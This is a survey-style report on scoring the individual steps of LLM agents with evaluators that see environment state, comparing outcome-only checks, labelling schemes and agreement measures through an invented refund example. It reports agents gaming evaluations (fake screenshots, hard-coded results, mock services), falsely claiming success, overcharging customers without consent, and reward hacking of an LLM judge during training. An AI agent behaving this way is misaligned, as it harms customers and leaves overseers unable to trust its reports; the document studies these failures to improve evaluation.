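# Scoring the individual steps of LLM agents with evaluators that see the environment's state, and how far to trust the scores

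## Agents, environment state and evaluators: the background

An LLM agent is a large language model that does a task by acting on an environment outside itself, such as a shop's order system, a web browser or a folder of source code. It calls a tool, clicks a button or runs some code, reads what comes back, and acts again until it ends the task. A quick way to check whether it did the task properly is to look at what it left behind at the end. Going through the run action by action takes much longer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people do this for 305 long desktop tasks in *OSWorld-Pro*, and each task took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours. Because this takes so long, many researchers now use a second language model, the LLM evaluator (many papers call it an LLM judge), to read the record of the run and score it.

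### How an agent runs

A task sets a goal, g. At time t the environment is in a state, s_t, which includes everything true of it, such as the rows of a database, the files on a disk or the settings of an application. The agent sees only an observation, o_t, which is some part or description of the state, such as a tool's output or a screenshot. It picks an action, a_t, based on the goal and its memory of what it has seen and done. The environment then moves to a new state, s_(t+1), and returns a new observation, and the loop repeats.

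A step is one action and the environment's response to it. A trajectory, or run, is all the steps of one attempt, in order. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations calls the attempt a trial and the record of it a transcript. A state transition, written (s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)), consists of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop of action and response as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which the next state depends on the current state and the action, and the decision-maker sees only part of the state.

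*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between an environment's state and an agent's observations. It simulates a shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders in a database that neither the agent nor the customer can see. The agent has fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database. If it tries to use a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, it receives the text "Error: payment not found". That text is the observation, while the profile is part of the state. The agent may misread the text, never ask for it, or tell the customer something that contradicts the database.

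The state also includes the customer. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) splits the hidden state of this shop into a snapshot of the database and the user's context, which covers who the user is, what they have revealed so far, and how far the conversation has progressed. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the user has tools too. Its telecom tasks let the user change settings on a simulated phone while the agent changes the account, so the environment can change without the agent acting, and what the agent saw two messages ago may be out of date.

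Papers use the word "state" loosely, so it helps to check what each one means by it. *TRCA* (2026) writes the transition as above, but its s_t holds only what the interaction shows, and its scoring rules deliberately have no access to the environment's hidden state. Work on desktop and phone agents often treats a screenshot as the state, but a screenshot is an observation. The page could read "refund submitted" while the payments table shows no refund.

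### A refund that ends well

An invented example recurs throughout this report. A customer asks a shop's support agent to refund an $80 order in full. The shop's policy requires the agent to run an eligibility check before any refund.

| Step | Action | What the agent observes | What changes in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifies the customer | Identity confirmed | Nothing |
| 2 | Looks up the order | One order, $80, paid | Nothing |
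| 3 | Reads the policy | Refunds need an eligibility check first | Nothing |
| 4 | Refunds $80 without running the check | Refund issued | The order goes from "paid" to "refunded, $80" |
| 5 | Replies that the refund is on its way | The customer's thanks | Nothing |

The customer was eligible, so if the agent had run the check, the customer would have passed and the database would hold the same rows as it does now.

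Outcome-only evaluation scores a run by its final state, deliverable or final reply, and by that standard it is right to pass this run. τ-bench scores runs this way, by multiplying two values that are each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, and the second is 1 if the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. Yao and colleagues note that a full score may be necessary for a successful run but not sufficient, because the agent might issue a return without the explicit user confirmation that the policy demands, much as happened with the $80 refund.

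Step-level evaluation gives each step its own label, such as correct, neutral or wrong, and it should mark the refund in step 4 as wrong. This is difficult because the customer, order and amount are all right, and even a complete view of the database before and after the step shows an ordinary refund. The refund is wrong because the agent skipped something the policy required earlier. An evaluator can detect this only if it has the policy and the preceding steps, so access to the state is not enough. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a check of the end state depends only on that state, whereas a trajectory is path-dependent.

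A failed run may also contain many sensible steps before the one that caused the failure. For *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for evaluators of desktop agents, annotators deliberately looked for bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones, treating a run's success and a step's correctness as separate matters.

### Measuring the evaluator

Someone has to check the evaluator in turn, usually against human labels or against faults planted in the run for the purpose. Take 100 steps, of which people marked 20 as wrong. The evaluator flags 25 steps, and 15 of those are among the 20. (These numbers are invented too.)

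- Recall is the share of real faults that the evaluator flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are real faults: 15 of 25, or 60%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of faultless steps that it flags: 10 of 80, or 12.5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement beyond chance: evaluator and people agree on 85 of the 100 steps, random labels in the same proportions would agree on 65, and (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) gives 0.57.

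Each of these measures can mislead on its own. An evaluator that flags every step has a recall of 100%. One that flags nothing still agrees with people on 80 of the 100 steps, and its failure to detect errors shows only in its kappa and recall, which are both 0. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, warns that recall can overstate an evaluator's ability to detect errors, and compares it with the flag rate on faultless runs. In those tests, a model instructed to check each step flagged 0 of 100 faultless runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to 3.6%.

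Kappa also depends on how common each label is. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two experts independently label each of 8,509 agent steps. The experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps, and the kappa was 0.767. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53%.

Papers use the same names for different quantities. *CUARewardBench* treats a correct step as the "positive" case, so its precision is the share of approved steps that are actually correct. It uses "negative predictive value" for the share of "wrong" verdicts that are right, which is precision in the list above. Wang and colleagues report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 for each label. In the invented example, the F1 is 0.67 for wrong steps and 0.90 for the others, so the same evaluator has a macro-F1 of 0.78, noticeably higher than its F1 for wrong steps.

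### Where step scores came from

Step labels began in mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared feedback on the final answer with feedback on each line of reasoning, and concluded that the first is a cheap route to right answers while the second helps if the reasoning itself has to be right. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then collected PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels (positive, negative or neutral) on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. With it they trained a process reward model, a model whose step scores serve to choose between solutions or to train another model. On recent exam questions, the solutions it picked were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers only. The two training sets were not comparable, but a smaller experiment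 with matched data pointed the same way. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, turned the matter into a test: 3,400 solutions, in each of which the evaluator must find the earliest wrong step or declare that there is none. They also counted how often a right answer rests on a wrong step. The share was 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest, olympiad-level set. (Their "F1" is yet another quantity, the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty and on faultless solutions. That formula applied to the invented example would give 0.81 instead of 0.67.)

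Partial credit came first for agents. Ma and colleagues split each task into subgoals and defined a progress rate, the largest share of subgoals satisfied in any state so far. For "put a clean egg in the microwave", the subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave, so opening the fridge raises the rate from 0 to 0.25. They checked subgoals by pattern matching, while *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses an LLM evaluator. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to judge web and phone runs, and these could return one verdict per run or one per step. The better evaluators matched the reference verdict in 74.4% to 92.9% of cases, but those were verdicts on whole runs, and the evaluator saw only the last screenshot and the list of actions. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues,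 2024) used an agent as the evaluator, which could find and open the files a coding agent had written. Over 55 tasks with 365 requirements, it agreed with the consensus of three human experts about 90% of the time, against about 70% for a plain LLM evaluator. On the runs of one coding agent, agreement rose from 65.03% to 90.44% as the evaluator gained the means to map, read and locate files. Agreement can also be misleading. In the same paper, the plain evaluator reached 84.15% on a system that met few requirements, mostly by answering "not met". *AJ-Bench* (2026) repeated the comparison on 155 tasks, and evaluators that could inspect the environment again did better.

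### Why agents are harder to score than proofs

Fan and colleagues argue that step scores matter for agents mainly because agents' actions can be irreversible. A wrong line in a derivation can be crossed out, but an agent that emails the wrong person or deletes a needed file has changed something outside its own reasoning. If the customer in the refund case had been ineligible, the shop would have lost $80 at step 4, even if the agent had noticed the mistake and apologised in step 5.

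Agents also have to explore, because they often do not know their environment. An agent that follows a valid link and gets a "page not found" error has made no progress, but it would be odd to call the step a mistake. Sometimes nobody can tell at the time whether a step was a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe an agent looking for an option in a menu with many closed sub-menus, where the subgoal may look impossible until the agent finds the option.

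There are also many valid ways to reach a goal. The support agent could just as well have read the policy before it looked up the order. An evaluator that compares a run with one reference sequence of actions will penalise such harmless differences, an objection that Pan and colleagues raise to the standard metric for Android agents. Scoring by subgoals allows more variation, but it requires suitable tasks. Ma and colleagues had to edit about 5% of their problems so that each had a single sequence of subgoals, and Wang and colleagues left out tasks whose subgoals did not build on one another. Mathematics problems also have alternative solutions, but a grader can usually check a line against the lines above it, while the merit of an action depends on a state that the grader may not be able to see.

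One way around these difficulties is to judge each step by how the run ended. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) summarizes earlier work on agents as holding that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and so has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. For many steps that may be the best estimate available. But this method would count the unchecked refund as correct, because that run ended well.

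## When checking only the outcome is enough, and when it is not

Passing the unchecked refund is correct if the shop wants to know whether eligible customers get their money. The pass is misleading if the shop wants to know whether it can leave this agent alone with the refund tool, because the agent would presumably have paid an ineligible customer too. Whether the pass matters also depends on how the shop checks the outcome. Three different checks are called "outcome-only", and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

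### Three outcome checks

A final-state program is ordinary code that compares the environment after the run with a target that someone wrote beforehand. τ-bench compares database rows, and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, uses rules to check the internal state of applications. A deliverable-only evaluator is a language model that sees only the output the task asked for, such as a chart, a report or a screenshot. A reply-only evaluator is a language model that reads only the agent's closing message. The agent writes the deliverable and the reply and can make things up in both, whereas the environment writes the database rows.

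Suppose the refund task also asks the agent to file a written receipt. The table gives the likely verdicts on four versions of the run if both evaluators can see the customer's request and the shop's policy but not the shop's records.

| What the agent did | Final-state program | Deliverable-only evaluator | Reply-only evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the check and refunded an eligible customer | Pass | Pass | Pass |
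| Skipped the check and refunded an ineligible customer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Issued no refund, but filed a receipt and said the money was on its way | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Did everything correctly, but told the customer to expect $60 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The program catches both runs that leave the wrong party with the money. Only the reply-only evaluator catches the wrong amount in the message, although τ-bench's check of the agent's replies can catch some errors of this kind.

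All three pass the original run. The shop could fix that without a step evaluator if the eligibility tool wrote a row to the database whenever it ran. A run that skipped the check would then lack the row and fail to match the target. This works for any requirement that can leave a trace in the state, but it is hard to see how the state could show whether an agent explained a fee honestly.

### Reaching the right state the wrong way

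Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run like the unchecked refund a corrupt success: the final state is right, but the agent broke a rule or misled someone on the way. To find out how common this is, they ran three agents four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. GPT-5 then served as the evaluator. It read the full transcript, the policy and the task's reference answer, and gave each run a 0 or a 1 on six points:

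- the agent's actions complied with the policy,
- it described the policy correctly,
- it did what it claimed to have done,
- it reported the data it had looked up correctly,
- it respected the user's wishes,
- it answered the user's questions.

The new score for a run is the benchmark's own score multiplied by all six values, so a single violation turns a pass into a fail.

| Agent | Retail, benchmark's score | Retail, no violations | Airline, benchmark's score | Airline, no violations |
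|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the agent and the domain. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 drops from second place to last.

In one airline run, Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got the customer's agreement, and then charged $209. The run received full marks because the final database matched the target and the task did not list any information that the replies had to contain. The database had no field for whether the customer had agreed to the price charged.

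The flags seem mostly right. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed 124. The check doesn't show how many corrupt successes GPT-5 failed to flag. They acknowledge that the scoring is strict, because misquoting a baggage allowance counts as much as taking money without consent. In the airline tasks, breaches of policy in what the agent did or offered made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Most of the others were false statements about policy or data. A company that cares only about forbidden actions would therefore count fewer corrupt successes than the table shows.

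*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap for evaluation that checks only the deliverables. Its 114 tasks require an agent to use both a graphical desktop and the command line. For example, the agent might have to spot a fault on a monitoring dashboard, edit a configuration file, and return to the dashboard to confirm the repair, with screenshots as evidence. The main evaluator is also an agent, which opens the files, looks at the images, and reads the record of the run. It also searches for nine kinds of cheating seen in pilot runs, where agents had drawn fake screenshots with a graphics library, typed the expected figures straight into the results, and set up a mock service that reported the right numbers. If the evaluator can quote evidence of cheating with a confidence of at least 0.85, the run scores 0. Otherwise, the score is either the average of eight ratings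 or the rating for the correctness of the deliverables, whichever is lower. A run passes at 0.8.

Li and colleagues then rescored the same runs with an evaluator that saw only the deliverables. The four GPT models scored 10.3 to 20.2 percentage points higher. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of tasks (about 61), compared with 33.3% (about 38) under the evaluator that read the trajectory. The agents are unlikely to have misunderstood what was expected, because their instructions explicitly prohibited fake screenshots and allowed them to skip a screenshot if they briefly explained why, though they would lose the points for it.

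Li and colleagues regard these gaps as lower bounds, since a benchmark without such a warning would presumably see more cheating. That holds only if the accusations are correct. GPT-5.5 was both the evaluator and one of the agents, and the paper is inconsistent about human checking, saying in one place that people audited a sample of the verdicts and in another that a co-author spot-checked every one. The two evaluators also differ in two ways, because the deliverable-only version neither reads the trajectory nor searches for cheating. The 20 points estimate the error when a language model grades deliverables, so they don't measure how large the error would have been if a program had checked the final state.

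Agents may also get the right answer without doing the task. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks for which essential tools were missing, and some agents produced the correct output anyway. In 91 of 100 such cases checked by hand, the agent had answered without calling any of the required tools. The paper suggests that the models may have memorised the answers, because the tasks came from public datasets. A check of the answer alone would count all of these cases as successes.

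### Claims of success that the state does not show

An agent can also fail but report success, for example by telling a customer that a refund is on its way when the order is still marked "paid". Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and looked for it in 9,876 public τ²-bench runs by eight models. Of the 1,730 runs that failed the final-state check, 616 ended with a message claiming success, which is 36% of the failed runs and about 6% of all runs. Among failed runs, the share was 45% in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. By model, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

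Advani identified the claims by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully", and human labels agreed with the result in 91.5% of 200 runs. The search does not test whether the particular claim was untrue. If an agent issued a refund as it said but forgot to change an address, it would fail the final-state check and could be counted as a false success. The figure for telecom may be low because the customer there has tools and can see whether the phone works. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain of its kind and had just 15 cases.

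A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem of interpreting messages because its agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field when they finish. These are coding agents that work with personal apps such as email and payments. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry in that field, the agent had written "success". These runs used older models, such as GPT-4o, and Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) points to the same weakness in agents that handle calendars, notes and email. In 95.4% of the runs that did not pass, writes to the real tools were missing, incomplete or misdirected, often after intermediate outputs that looked plausible.

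An evaluator that sees only the reply has little chance of noticing any of this. Advani's evaluators read the whole run and did not do much better. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that the evaluator finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best result across five models and five ways of prompting them was 0.64. Telling the evaluator to go through the run turn by turn gave at most 0.59, and adding the full task specification gave at most 0.63. Advani thinks evaluators take confident language as evidence of completion, which fits the finding that the best result came from a prompt that left out the closing message. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse.

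All five evaluator models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The comparison with a final-state program is also partly circular, because the program's verdict defines a false success. Still, the evaluators could see the agent's tool calls and their results, and they did little better than chance. Checking the state seems a much safer way to find out whether something happened than having a model read more of the transcript.

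### When the program is wrong

All of this assumes that the program's verdict is correct, but sometimes it is wrong. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran an evaluator that uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on about 1,000 runs that had already been judged by rules. The two verdicts differed on 71 runs. A person reviewed those 71 without knowing which verdict came from which source, and agreed with the evaluator on 48 and with the rules on 23.

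The rules were wrong in about two-thirds of the 71 runs where they and the evaluator disagreed, but that is not their overall error rate. Across all 1,000 runs, the rules made at least 48 errors (about 5%) and the evaluator at least 23 (about 2%). The true counts may be higher, because the recheck left out the roughly 930 runs where the two agreed, and both may have been wrong in some of those.

Wan and colleagues give three reasons why rules fail:

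- A goal can have more valid results than anyone can list. No rule can grade the instruction to draw a picture.
- A rule that reads an application's internal state can stop working when the application changes version.
- The stored answer can go out of date, for example when a task asks for the name of a company's chief executive and the company appoints a new one.

Failing runs that actually succeeded may be the most damaging problem for web agents. Wan and colleagues cite figures from AgentRewardBench, a set of web runs that people labelled as successes or failures. Of the runs that the rules passed, 83.8% were real successes, but the rules passed only 55.9% of all real successes.

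Targets can also be wrong in subtler ways. Cao and colleagues describe how two agents handled an airline task in which a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy does not let her cancel. The target is an unchanged database. GPT-5 refused to cancel, tried to transfer the customer to a human although she had ruled that out, and eventually offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy permits. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. It received full marks, but would have received 0 if it had booked the flight. Mistral-Large-3 promised the customer a cancellation that the policy forbids and a $100 certificate she was not entitled to. It ran out of turns before it could act, and also received full marks.

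### Failing at the first subgoal or the ninth

On a task with ten subgoals that build on one another, one agent might fail at the first subgoal while another completes eight and fails at the ninth. A check of the final state scores both 0, even though the second agent may need only a small fix.

This makes it hard to see progress on long tasks. Suppose an agent completes each subgoal with probability p, independently of the others, and stops at its first failure. It completes all ten subgoals with probability p¹⁰. If a better model raises p from 0.5 to 0.7, the pass rate rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, a difference that could easily be missed with a benchmark of 100 tasks. The average number of subgoals completed more than doubles, from 1.0 to 2.3.

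Li and colleagues report average scores alongside pass rates, and their results show how the two can differ. Qwen3.5-397B and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B each passed only one of 114 tasks, but their average scores were 0.318 and 0.092. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same average score, 0.466 and 0.465, but their pass rates were 33.3% and 22.8%. GPT-5.4 seems to have got about as far on average but finished less often.

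If the subgoals are visible in the state, a program can give partial credit without step scores by checking the subgoals one at a time, as Ma and colleagues did with their progress rate. For some tasks, partial credit would be misleading. If a customer wants a refund and the agent replies politely and looks up the order correctly but never issues the refund, partial credit would overstate what the agent achieved.

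### What outcome checks do well

Final-state programs take little compute to run because they don't need a model. A single evaluator call took about four seconds in Advani's setup, and evaluators that work as agents make many calls per run. The time and compute saved can go toward repeated attempts, which show how consistently an agent succeeds. GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 58% of the tasks. Writing the programs takes more work than running them, because someone has to work out the target state for each task and a way to read the state of each application.

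They also give the same final state the same verdict every time, so inconsistent grading can't explain a change in score between two versions of an agent. Confident language, which apparently misled Advani's evaluators, doesn't affect them.

Most importantly, outcome checks accept any route to the target, including one nobody had thought of. Evaluators that read the trajectory sometimes mark harmless differences as errors. Some of the seven false alarms in the airline tasks arose because GPT-5 treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different things. But programs can be just as strict about harmless differences in the final state, as the 55.9% on AgentRewardBench shows.

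Some evidence suggests that rules are harder to exploit during training. Wan and colleagues trained an agent for 75 steps, using the verdicts of an existing evaluator, CUAJudge, as the reward. The share of runs that CUAJudge passed rose by 30.1 percentage points, while the share that OSWorld's rules passed rose by only 5.1. Much of the apparent improvement probably came from the agent learning to satisfy CUAJudge rather than complete the tasks. However, the comparison favors the rules, because the agent was not trained on their verdicts.

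### Choosing a check

A program that checks only the final state is enough when someone can specify every acceptable final state, that state reflects everything that mattered during the run, and the only question is how often the agent succeeds. Code that has to pass a good test suite in a disposable sandbox often comes close to meeting these conditions. When real customers or real money are involved, the final state usually doesn't reflect everything that mattered.

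| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | Final-state program |
| The conditions hold, but nearly every run fails | Final-state program that also checks subgoals |
| The policy restricts the route, or some actions are irreversible | Final-state program and step scores |
| The result is a deliverable that no program can grade | Evaluator that sees the deliverable and how the agent made it |
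| Nobody can say in advance what the right final state is | Step scores, with programs for whatever parts of the state they can check |
| The agent fails and its developers want to know where | Step scores on the failed runs |

When a program checks the outcome and an evaluator scores the steps, it makes sense to run the program first. Step scores can then reveal corrupt successes among the runs that pass and help locate the cause of failure in the runs that fail. Averaging the two results would be a mistake in a case like the refund, because four good steps and a correct database would outweigh the one bad step that the shop needs to know about. Cao and colleagues avoid this by multiplying instead of averaging.

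Step scores also introduce errors, which matter most when violations are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 passing runs are corrupt, and that the evaluator flags half of these and 10% of the other 90. Then 9 of its 14 flags are false. Reviewing the 14 flagged runs by hand is a good way to find five bad refunds, if the shop has someone to do it. But if the shop rejects every flagged run automatically, it would probably do better to have the eligibility tool write that extra row.

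## Defining a step and the label it gets

If the shop wants step scores, someone has to decide what counts as a step, what the label should express, and whether the labeller may consider later events. Researchers have chosen differently, and depending on those choices, the same five actions in the refund run can score anywhere from 33% to 100%, even if everyone applies the rules correctly.

### What counts as one step

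The refund table has one row for each action and its response, but other records divide a run differently. Fan and colleagues count each message from the agent as a step, and a message may contain a reply, a tool call or several tool calls at once. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a set of evaluator comments that people then checked, treats each call to the agent's model as a step. In Wang and colleagues' desktop tasks, a step is usually a single click or a bit of typing, and clicks of all kinds make up about 60% of actions.

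The size of a step also depends on the agent. Desktop agents can put several actions into one snippet of code. Wang and colleagues suggest this is one reason Kimi K3 averaged only 42 steps per task even though it wrote more text than any other agent they tested. If the support agent had made its first three tool calls in one message, the run would have three steps instead of five. Two of them would be wrong under Fan and colleagues' rules, so the share of good steps would fall from 60% to 33%. Counting only tool calls as steps would leave the agent's reply to the customer unscored, including any false statements in it.

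Subgoals avoid some of this, because they don't depend on how an agent groups its actions into steps. The desktop runs average 55 steps and 9.2 subgoals, or about six steps per subgoal. But someone has to write the list of subgoals, and a mistake within a subgoal doesn't affect its label if the agent still completes the subgoal.

In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary text annotation tools don't represent steps or tool calls, so it is unclear what the smallest unit should be. Their software converts six formats of agent record into an ordered list of steps, with smaller steps nested inside larger ones. On one set of runs, it reproduced all 235 units from an earlier manual study. Software can evidently apply a definition of a step consistently once people have chosen one.

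### Correct, useful, allowed or best

Whether a step is correct, whether it is useful and whether policy allows it are separate questions. The unchecked refund gave the customer what they asked for, but the policy prohibited it. Fan and colleagues combine these questions in one label. A step must be correct and clearly useful to get a +1, and a step that violates policy gets a −1 however useful it was. One number per step is easy to average, but a −1 doesn't show whether the agent misread something, broke a rule or got stuck.

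*Safety Sentry* (2026) labels only whether the agent should go ahead. The labeller sees the proposed action and what came before it, and chooses "execute", "ask" or "refuse". "Ask" is for acceptable actions where it is unclear what the user wants or what the action should apply to, while "refuse" is for actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants. The unchecked refund would presumably get "refuse", since the customer's wishes can't replace the eligibility check. However, an agent that kept looking up the same order without making progress could get "execute" every time, because the lookups are harmless.

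Another approach compares an action with an alternative. Fan and colleagues describe an earlier test set, Agent-RewardBench, of about 1,100 pairs of responses, in which the evaluator has to pick the better response from each pair. Comparisons are useful for choosing what an agent should do next. At step 4, for example, running the check is clearly better than issuing the refund. Comparisons are less useful for scoring a finished run, because the better of two bad actions still gets chosen. Sometimes neither option is better, as when the support agent chooses whether to look up the order or read the policy first.

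### What the labeller may know

Fan and colleagues instruct the evaluator to judge each step only on the information available at that point. By this standard, issuing the refund without checking eligibility is wrong even if the customer turns out to be eligible.

The human labels in Wan and colleagues' work depend on what happens after a step. A step is an error only if it harms the final result or if a later step uses its wrong result. A detour counts as correct if the agent recovers from it, and so does ignoring a warning. The refund would probably count as correct too, because the customer was eligible. If an ineligible customer had sent the same messages, the agent would have known and done the same things, but the step would be an error.

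Hindsight helps identify which steps damaged a result and avoids penalising exploration that turned out to be harmless. But a label that depends on luck seems a poor basis for deciding whether to trust the agent with refunds.

In practice, labelling schemes mix the two standards. Fan and colleagues also allow a 0 instead of a −1 for an incorrect statement that nothing later relies on, which the labeller can only know by reading ahead. Their evaluator receives the whole run at once, so it sees the later steps and has to ignore them. Wang and colleagues count a subgoal as complete only in the agent's final attempt at it, so the labeller has to know whether the agent later started over.

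Pisupati and colleagues enforce the restriction by giving the evaluator only what the agent had seen, because an evaluator meant to stop bad actions has to work while the agent is still running. But the people who checked its flags saw the entire run, so they may sometimes have disagreed with the evaluator because they had more information.

### Four ways to label a step

**Correct, neutral or wrong.** Fan and colleagues give every message from the agent one of three labels:

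- +1: the step is factually correct and clearly advances the task, for example through a correct tool call, a decision that reduces uncertainty, or the correction of an earlier mistake.
- 0: the step is reasonable but has little or no clear effect, such as a redundant restatement or a valid link that returns a "page not found" error.
- −1: the step is incorrect or harmful. The agent may have misread a tool's output, made up evidence, violated a policy, or repeated a failed action without really changing its approach.

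The labels also follow an error-propagation rule. After a step gets a −1, later steps also get a −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something that doesn't depend on it. Without this rule, an agent could get credit for competent work based on a false premise. Annotators also don't have to decide whether a sensible step that follows from a mistake is right or wrong.

The drawback is that the score now depends on how long the agent continues after its mistake. Suppose the customer asks three more questions about the refund and the agent answers them truthfully. All three answers still get a −1, and the share of positive steps falls from 60% to 38%. An agent that gives up quickly can therefore score higher than one that keeps trying. Fan and colleagues saw this with the small model Qwen3-4B. It had the lowest success rate of their five agents but a relatively high share of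 correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks.

**Four nested fields.** Wang and colleagues have annotators fill in four fields for each step, in this order:

1. Targeted: which subgoal is the agent working toward? The answer can be "none", and it is occasionally more than one.
2. Feasible: could the agent still complete that subgoal in this environment if it acted appropriately from here on?
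3. Progressed: did the step observably advance the subgoal? An attempt is not enough, and checking earlier work usually doesn't count.
4. Completed: is this the step at which the agent first fully achieved the subgoal?

If the first field is "none", the other three are automatically "no". If the subgoal is infeasible, the step can't advance or complete it. No field records whether the agent was allowed to do what it did.

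Wan and colleagues' evaluator puts each step into one of nine classes, each with a score for training agents. When the researchers test the evaluator, they reduce the nine classes to two by counting three as errors and the other six as non-errors.

| Class | Meaning | Score | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes a subgoal | +0.15 | No |
| Correct decision | Picks the right option when the choice takes more than matching text | +0.10 | No |
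| Error correction | Reverses an earlier wrong action | +0.05 | No |
| Neutral | Belongs to the correct workflow but fits no other class | 0 | No |
| Off path | A detour or part of a wrong strategy | −0.05 | No |
| Missed correction | Continues despite a clear sign of a problem | −0.05 | No |
| Meaningless | Repeats an action with a known result that no later step needs | −0.05 | Yes |
| Wrong action | Causes a wrong final result, or a later step uses its wrong result | −0.15 | Yes |
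| False claim | Reports an incomplete task as done, when no earlier wrong action caused the failure | −0.15 | Yes |

Wan and colleagues say this split approximates the hindsight standard of their human labels. The approximation is loose for meaningless steps, since repeating an action to no effect doesn't usually harm the result. The scheme also treats the consequences of a mistake very differently from error propagation. If the support agent refunds an ineligible customer and then reports success, the scheme labels the refund a wrong action and, for that reason, doesn't label the report a false claim. Fan and colleagues would count both steps as wrong.

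**An error flag with a critique.** Pisupati and colleagues have the evaluator write a short critique of each step and then say whether the step contains an error. People read the critique of each flagged step and decide whether it is "spot on", whether it has the right location but poor reasoning, or whether the evaluator shouldn't have flagged the step at all. This can reveal an evaluator that flags the refund for a bad reason, such as believing the amount was wrong.

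The evaluator is also instructed to flag inefficient or unnecessary steps. If the support agent looked up the same order twice, the second lookup would be an error, just like the unchecked refund. Wan and colleagues would also label it an error, as a meaningless step. Wang and colleagues' annotators would only record that it made no progress, and under Fan and colleagues' rules it would probably get a 0.

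### The refund run under each scheme

The table gives the likely labels for the five steps, assuming that the subgoals are to verify the customer, find the order, issue the refund and inform the customer.

| Scheme | 1. Verify | 2. Look up | 3. Read policy | 4. Refund | 5. Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, −1 with error propagation | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 60% |
| +1, 0, −1 with each step judged independently | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 80% |
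| Error flag with critique | No error | No error | No error | Error | No error | 80% |
| Progress toward a subgoal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Subgoals completed | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Nine classes reduced to two | No error | No error | No error | No error | No error | 100% |

The agent scores 80% under all three labels, but the score doesn't mean the same thing each time. Under two of the labels, the agent loses credit for the unchecked refund. Under the third, which measures progress, it gets credit for the refund but loses credit for reading the policy, which was not a subgoal.

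The scores of 100% depend on what counts as a subgoal. If the shop adds the eligibility check to its list, the agent completes four of five subgoals, or 80%. The shop would probably leave the check out if it followed Wan and colleagues' instructions, which define subgoals as outcomes that the user can see. The refund might even be a milestone, the class with the highest score.

Real runs show similar differences. In Wang and colleagues' human labels, 59.8% of steps made progress and 10.6% completed a subgoal, while the agents completed 65.3% of all subgoals. A summary could report any of these as the agent's step-level or process score, so a percentage means little without the rules behind it. Whether error propagation makes the scores more useful for choosing between runs depends on the evaluator.

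### How far people agree

If two people often disagree about a label, an evaluator can't consistently match both. Human agreement therefore limits how precisely anyone can test an evaluator.

| What people labelled | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| +1, 0 or −1 | Two experts who could see labels suggested by models | 89.1%, kappa 0.767 |
| +1, 0 or −1 in 100 of the same runs | New annotators without suggestions, against the final labels | 84.06% |
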